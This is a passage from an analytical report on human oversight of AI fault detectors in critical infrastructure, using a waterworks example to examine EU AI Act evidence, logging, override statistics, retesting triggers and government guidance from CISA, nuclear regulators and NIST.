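The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents that could help to demonstrate compliance. The provider supplies 20, the deployer supplies 11, and they share one. The only document about forced errors is the provider's manual describing the function. The list doesn't include a record of how many errors people caught, so a provider and a utility could produce all 32 documents without reporting any test results. A careful utility would still have results to show, because the guideline tells deployers to analyse the responses, but the guideline doesn't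 set a number of trials or a pass mark.

### What the provider knows and what the utility knows

Suppose two waterworks buy the same detector, and their operators have the same response times. At the first, the standby pump starts from the control room, and operators are late in 12% of cases. At the second, the pump is ten minutes' drive away, and operators are late in 74% of cases, even though the provider's technical documentation and declaration are the same for both.

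The AI Act requires the provider's instructions for use to state the detector's accuracy and how the provider measured it, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy, the oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The utility controls most of the other factors that determine whether oversight works.

| Subject | Facts the provider should supply | Facts the utility should supply |
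|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of test faults missed, detection delay, and conditions that make either worse | Condition of the sensors, and results of replaying its own recorded faults |
| Alarm load | Expected false alarm rate and how the threshold affects it | Actual false alarms, plus alarms from every other system the operator watches |
| Time | When the alarm appears after a fault starts | Process safety time, and response times on each shift |
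| Wrong advice | Known types of error, a forced-error mode, and results with test users | Errors its own crews accepted or rejected |
| Stopping the AI | What the stop command does, including when the server has frozen | What controls the pump afterwards, and results of fallback drills |
| People | Skills and training the overseer needs | Staffing, workload, authority to act and recent practice |

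An assessor who examined only the provider could confirm that the screen displays the right readings and that the stop command works. The assessor couldn't see that the night-shift operator also watches 40 other systems, or that a manager complains whenever someone interrupts the supply.

The Act doesn't require a second assessment that would close this gap. It defines conformity assessment as a check of the requirements for the AI system itself, which excludes the utility's duties to provide competent staff and follow the instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias "asymmetric". The provider has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but the utility mostly controls the workload and routines that encourage it.

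A purchase contract could bring the two sets of evidence together. The provider would agree to replay the waterworks' recorded faults and supply a forced-error mode, and the waterworks would agree to run the crew trials and share the results.

### What the logs have to contain

Evidence from before launch goes out of date, so the Act also requires records from operation. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who verified each result, but not for infrastructure. A detector that logged only its scores and alarms might therefore comply without recording what the operator did next.

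Two planned standards on logging for AI systems, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, should add detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

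The public sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on events that help to analyse hazards, may indicate a substantial modification, or help deployers monitor the system. Its only heading about people who review outputs is in the part on biometrics. AESIA's Spanish guideline refers to this draft by an earlier title that included human oversight, so readers may look here for rules on oversight, but that subject is now in part 3.

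AESIA recommends recording both the action the AI proposed or took and the one the person finally took. At the waterworks, the detector logs the alarm and the SCADA system logs the command to the pump, so the utility has to combine the two logs and keep their clocks synchronised.

It should also keep the logs for much longer than the six-month minimum. With an average of one dosing fault a year, there is about a 60% chance that six months of logs contain no real fault.

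### Records that help, and why few overrides prove little

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first action | Late responses, and differences between shifts | A click to acknowledge the alarm looks like a response |
| Overrides, with the AI's advice and the operator's reason | Bad advice, or operators who distrust good advice | Advice that operators wrongly accepted leaves no override |
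| Faults that someone later confirmed the detector had missed | The detector's blind spots | Faults that nobody ever discovers aren't counted |
| Later checks of alarms and accepted diagnoses | How often operators were right | The engineer may have no reliable way to find out the truth |
| Model version, threshold, screen layout and staffing | What had changed before performance did | Several changes at once are hard to separate |

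A low override rate does not prove that the diagnostic aid and its crew are performing well. Suppose an attentive crew uses a good aid and an inattentive crew uses a poor one. Each aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, and each crew rejects 1% of the correct ones.

| | Good aid, attentive crew | Poor aid, inattentive crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong diagnoses the crew rejects | 9 | 10 |
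| Correct diagnoses the crew rejects | 10 | 9 |
| Total overrides | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong diagnoses the crew accepts | 1 | 90 |

The override rate is 1.9% in both cases, but the second crew accepts 90 times as many wrong diagnoses. The utility can tell the two cases apart by having an engineer compare a random 50 accepted diagnoses with maintenance records and laboratory samples. The chance of finding no errors would be 95% for the good aid with the attentive crew and less than 1% for the poor aid with the inattentive crew. The utility can also use forced errors, because the test team knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

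Missed faults accumulate much more slowly, at about one every ten years at this waterworks. The provider can learn faster through post-market monitoring, the Act's term for collecting and reviewing experience from systems in use. If 50 similar waterworks used the detector, it would miss about five faults a year across all of them. But the provider will learn about those faults only if the utilities discover and report them.

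The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so most of these cases won't qualify. If the operator spots a missed fault in the eighteenth minute and no unsafe water leaves the plant, there is probably no serious incident to report. So the contract should require the waterworks to tell the provider about near misses, and the provider to tell its customers about faults missed elsewhere.

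### When to test again

The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A utility that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

Planned retraining usually doesn't require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This is reasonable because a new assessment every month would discourage providers from correcting drift, but a vague description could cover almost anything. If the description says "monthly retraining, with no more than 12% of the standard test faults missed" instead of just "monthly retraining", the waterworks can check whether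 the provider has stayed within the limit.

The definition also covers only changes to the AI system, while many of the changes that weaken oversight happen in the control room.

| Change | New conformity assessment? | What the waterworks should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the limits the provider set in advance | No | Fault replays and a count of false alarms |
| Unplanned change to the model that affects compliance | Yes | Fault replays and crew trials |
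| Using an alarm-only detector to control the pump | Yes, because its purpose changes | Every test, including the fallback drill |
| Cutting the night shift from two operators to one | No | Timed drills at night |
| Adding other systems that send the operator alarms | Probably not | Timed drills, and a check for alarms that operators dismiss unread |
| Higher peak flow through the plant | No | The time budget, then timed drills |

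The waterworks can also use the records to decide when to retest, even if nobody has knowingly changed anything. It might repeat its crew trials if false alarms double within a month, if the engineer finds more than one wrong diagnosis among the 50 accepted ones, or if someone confirms that the detector missed a fault. It should set these limits before launch, because a manager who chooses them after a bad month will have a reason to choose lenient ones.

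## What government guidance asks for and what it leaves unspecified

Where no law like the EU AI Act applies, a utility seeking official advice on human oversight of AI has to rely on voluntary guidance. The most relevant is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published in December 2025. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements. Most of the agencies deal with cybersecurity or intelligence, and none regulates how a waterworks treats its water.

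### When a person should step in

CISA and its partners start from the principle that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to decide when to bring that person in, but they don't discuss how much time the person should then have. Suppose such a threshold alerted the waterworks operator 15 minutes after a dosing fault began. Changing over the pumps and waiting for the water to recover would take the remaining five minutes, so the operator would have no time to think.

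The agencies also want staff to learn to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. In an example from the news site CyberScoop, an AI model flags an unusual compressor temperature, and staff should compare it with readings on the plant floor before taking corrective action. Checking first makes sense if the corrective action can wait. At the waterworks, a ten-minute trip to a pump would take most of the 13 minutes available, so operators might do better to switch pumps first and check afterwards.

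### False alarms, logs and explanations

The agencies advise owners to find out how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with "the base rate of true positives". For the waterworks, that means comparing 526 false alarms a year with 0.9 true ones, or 53 with 0.9 if the software groups false alarms into ten-minute clusters. The agencies don't specify whether to count individual alarms or clusters, or what ratio is acceptable.

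The guidance includes a fictional business case for an AI that predicts generator failures. The AI has to warn staff 30 days before a failure, reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and leave a fifth of the network's bandwidth free. The case gives no figure for false alarms and requires only that they be "rare", and that alarms provide context and remain actionable, so that operators don't become fatigued. The manager of the waterworks could reasonably call one false alarm a week rare, although 58 of every 59 alarms would be false.

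The guidance is more specific about logging. It advises utilities to record the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from any user's or machine's. An investigator could then tell whether the AI or the operator changed the pump speed. The recommended audit trail covers the AI's own data, so the waterworks would still have to add the operator's response from its SCADA logs.

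The agencies encourage owners to explore tools that explain an AI's decisions, but call it "an open question" whether these tools would be adequate for OT. That caution seems justified, because the explanations in Fung and colleagues' tests often pointed to the wrong sensor or actuator.

The agencies write that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection as an owner's processes mature. That shift could weaken oversight. If the waterworks replaced a fixed low-concentration alarm with its AI detector, operators would lose a warning that might catch faults the AI misses. Keeping both the alarm and the detector would be safer.

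### Testing the AI and reverting to other systems

The agencies recommend testing in stages. Engineers start with simple trials on test equipment to find problems quickly. They then use more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and move the AI into the working plant only after "sufficient testing". Virtual controllers can save time when physical effects don't matter. These stages work well for testing a detector, but the agencies don't ask for a crew to respond to its alarms at any stage.

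The agencies also acknowledge a lack of AI standards for OT, because current international standards mostly fit office IT. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, on cybersecurity guidance, baseline security requirements and the data supply chain. All three concern the security of AI, so meeting them, like holding an IEC 62443 certificate, is unlikely to show whether an operator responds in time.

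The most useful advice for the waterworks may be to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. Utilities' safety and incident plans should also include procedures for bypassing or replacing a failed AI. Purchase contracts should specify when operators can disable AI features, and suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

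### Principles from three nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. It has even less formal force than the joint guidance, because it carries a disclaimer that it is neither requirements nor guidance. But its analysis of human oversight goes further in some respects.

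The regulators classify AI by how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people can check the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them, they need a robust way to verify every one. If people can't check an output "within a reasonable time limit", either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

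An AI that adjusts the dosing pump every few seconds belongs in the second group. The alarm-only detector seems to belong in the first, but when it misses a fault, the operator has no alarm to verify. The waterworks would therefore need a way to check the dose even when nothing prompts the operator to.

The regulators warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works, and so no longer be "an effective backup". They want designers to consider how the person or the AI will recognise that the person needs to take over, how the handover will work, and when the AI may resume control. Utilities could easily overlook this last step. After a fallback drill, the waterworks operator needs a rule for deciding whether to reconnect the AI, particularly if nobody yet knows why it commanded the wrong dose.

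In the paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC also raise a serious objection to proving oversight with numbers. They say that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. Replaying 1,000 dosing faults gives a miss rate only for faults like those in the test. The regulators propose relying on simpler, independent systems to limit the harm, such as fixed limits on the AI's output. At the waterworks, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor would serve the same purpose.

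The three regulators planned further work. Slides from a December 2024 briefing, published by the nuclear security institute WINS (2024), include proposed future activities for the group. The US regulator's web page on AI presents the 2024 paper as part of a continuing collaboration (NRC).

### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is developing a critical infrastructure profile, or sector-specific version, of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short outline, launched the work on 7 April. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to help infrastructure operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system, and to include "practical, actionable, and measurable steps".

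Some of the outline's examples would help the waterworks. One is a plant-monitoring system that staff watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". If the waterworks began drawing water from a reservoir that was missing from the detector's training data, such a check could warn operators before they relied on the detector's output. Another is an AI that degrades gracefully and alerts human supervisors to take additional measures. The outline doesn't specify how quickly the supervisors should respond.

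NIST uses the web page for its *Concept Note* to invite people from every infrastructure sector to join a mailing list and comment. No draft of the profile appeared to be available in early December 2026.

NIST is also revising its general guide to OT security. It released a draft on 21 September 2026 and accepted comments until 30 November. The draft adds water and wastewater systems to the introduction and expands the advice on network monitoring, but NIST's summary of the changes doesn't mention AI.

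### What the three documents cover

The table compares the joint guidance, the nuclear principles and NIST's concept note. "In part" means the document recommends something related but leaves out an important element. None of the documents requires any of these items.

| Item | Joint guidance (CISA) | Nuclear principles (CNSC, ONR and NRC) | Concept note (Sheh and Stanley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseer | In part: "clear roles and responsibilities" (section 3.1) | In part: describe which roles go to people and which to AI (section 5) | Absent: mentions "human supervisors" |
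| Maximum response time | Absent: warns that problems can escalate before operators notice (4.1) | Absent: refers to a "reasonable time limit" (3) | Absent: mentions alerting supervisors |
| Tolerable false alarm load | In part: compare false positives with the base rate (4.1) | Absent: suggests additional alarms for questionable AI performance (5) | Absent |
| Seeded-error test of operators | Absent: "red teaming" tests the AI (4.1) | Absent: suggests training people to identify AI failures (5) | Absent: supports "rigorous testing" of systems |
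| Number of trials | Absent: "sufficient testing" (3.3) | Absent: warns against relying on testing alone (8) | Absent |
| Pass criterion | In part: performance thresholds for the AI (3.4) | In part: "quantifiable metrics" for the model (7) | Absent: promises "measurable steps" |
| Independent assessor | Absent: regular audits, with no mention of independence (3.1) | Absent: each regulator may make its own assessment (2) | Absent |
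| Retest trigger | In part: continuous validation of the AI (3.1, 4.1) | In part: monitoring for drift (7) | Absent: gives monitoring for changed conditions as an example |

The performance measures in the table cover the AI but not how well a crew catches its mistakes. The nuclear column understates what a nuclear plant may have to do, because the principles refer developers to existing standards and call for a check for gaps. A US plant that followed them would find the NRC's guides on timing manual actions and validating control rooms, which call for demonstrations with real crews. The joint guidance gives waterworks managers no such referral.

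### What the waterworks manager still wouldn't know

Suppose the manager follows all the advice in the joint guidance. The waterworks has an inventory of its AI, written procedures, trained operators, complete logs, a tested detector and a way to bypass it. The manager still couldn't use the guidance to answer several questions:

- How quickly must an operator respond to a dosing alarm?
- Is one true alarm in 585 acceptable?
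- Would the night shift notice a fault that the detector missed?
- How many drills are enough, and how many failures are too many?
- Does someone outside the project need to judge the results?
- Must crews repeat the drills after the night shift is cut from two operators to one?

The manager would also struggle to set the threshold for abandoning the AI. Suppose, as in the crew-test example, that operators fail in 12% of the faults the detector catches and 70% of those it misses. If the detector misses a share q of all faults, the overall failure rate is:

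0.12 × (1 − q) + 0.70 × q = 0.12 + 0.58q

If the same operators would fail in 40% of faults without the detector, they do better with it until it misses about 48% of faults. If they would fail in only 20% without it, they do better with it only until it misses about 14%. The manager therefore can't choose a sensible miss-rate threshold without testing the crew with the AI switched off, which the agencies don't suggest. The calculation assumes that operators don't change how closely they watch the process as the detector gets worse.

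It would be hard to tell from real faults when the detector had crossed the threshold. With one dosing fault a year, a detector that had started missing half of them would take two years on average to miss one. Replaying 50 test faults every month would reveal the change almost immediately, because the detector would miss about 25 instead of the usual five.

### Why official guidance avoids numbers

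Plants differ too much for a single required response time. If a government required operators to respond within ten minutes, an operator who took nine would pass at both of the waterworks compared earlier. That would be soon enough at the first but six minutes too late at the second, where someone has to drive to the standby pump. Any limit that a person could meet would be too long for a short circuit on a power line.

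A reasonable numerical limit can still be a poor target. The waterworks detector, for example, easily meets the usual alarm benchmarks even though almost all of its alarms are false. An official limit on response times might encourage operators to acknowledge alarms quickly instead of investigating them.

Smaller utilities would also find extensive testing difficult. CSET's workshop report *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* found that differences in resources, within and between sectors, strongly affect how infrastructure providers manage AI risks. It recommends more help with money, data and staff for the providers with the fewest resources. According to CyberScoop, many power and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement. A town with five crews could not realistically meet a rule that required a full-scope simulator and 29 clean trials per crew.

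Attention to security may be another reason. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, drew on roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration. They cover basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences and resilience during disruption. But a utility could improve its defences against intruders without learning whether its operators catch a wrong diagnosis.

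### Letting each plant set its own limits

These objections are convincing against a national response time or a fixed number of drills, but much weaker against a rule that each plant must work out, explain and test its own limits. The waterworks can calculate its 13-minute limit from the speed of the detector, the pump and the water, and a plant with a faster process would get a shorter limit by the same method.

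Regulators already use this approach elsewhere. The NRC expects a nuclear plant to compare its own crew's demonstrated time with the time available in a particular fire. NERC's binding rules for the North American grid require a time limit for correcting each overload or similar condition that could set off a cascading blackout. The limit can vary but can't exceed 30 minutes. NERC also requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. These rules apply whether or not the control room uses AI.

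A plant that sets its own limits could choose lenient ones. The rule should therefore require the plant to derive its time limit from the process safety time under the worst conditions it expects, and to set the pass mark before testing begins. Someone outside the project should check both. That check could be fairly brief, because the reviewer can examine the time budget and drill records without repeating every test.

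The requirement could also depend on how much the plant relies on its operators. Occasional drills might be enough if an automatic shut-off with its own sensor would stop the unsafe water. If the operator is the only safeguard within the 20 minutes, the plant should provide much stronger evidence or install such a shut-off.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, give a reason not to wait for complete standards. They compare the spread of AI in infrastructure with utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and they expect AI to leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene. They argue that safeguards will become much more expensive once infrastructure depends on AI. At the waterworks, it would be easier to require a forced-error mode before buying the detector than to add one later. It would also be easier to measure how the crew performs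 without AI while operators still have recent practice working without it.

A small utility could start with short drills in the working plant. If each of five crews did one every three months, the utility would run 20 a year. If all 20 succeeded and the results were independent, the utility could say with 95% confidence that the crews fail less than about 14% of the time. If results from the same crew were correlated as in the earlier example, that limit would be about 25%. Both limits are too high to support a claimed failure probability of 0.1, but the drills would probably expose a very weak crew. A crew that failed half the time would have a 94% chance of failing at least one of its four drills in the first year.
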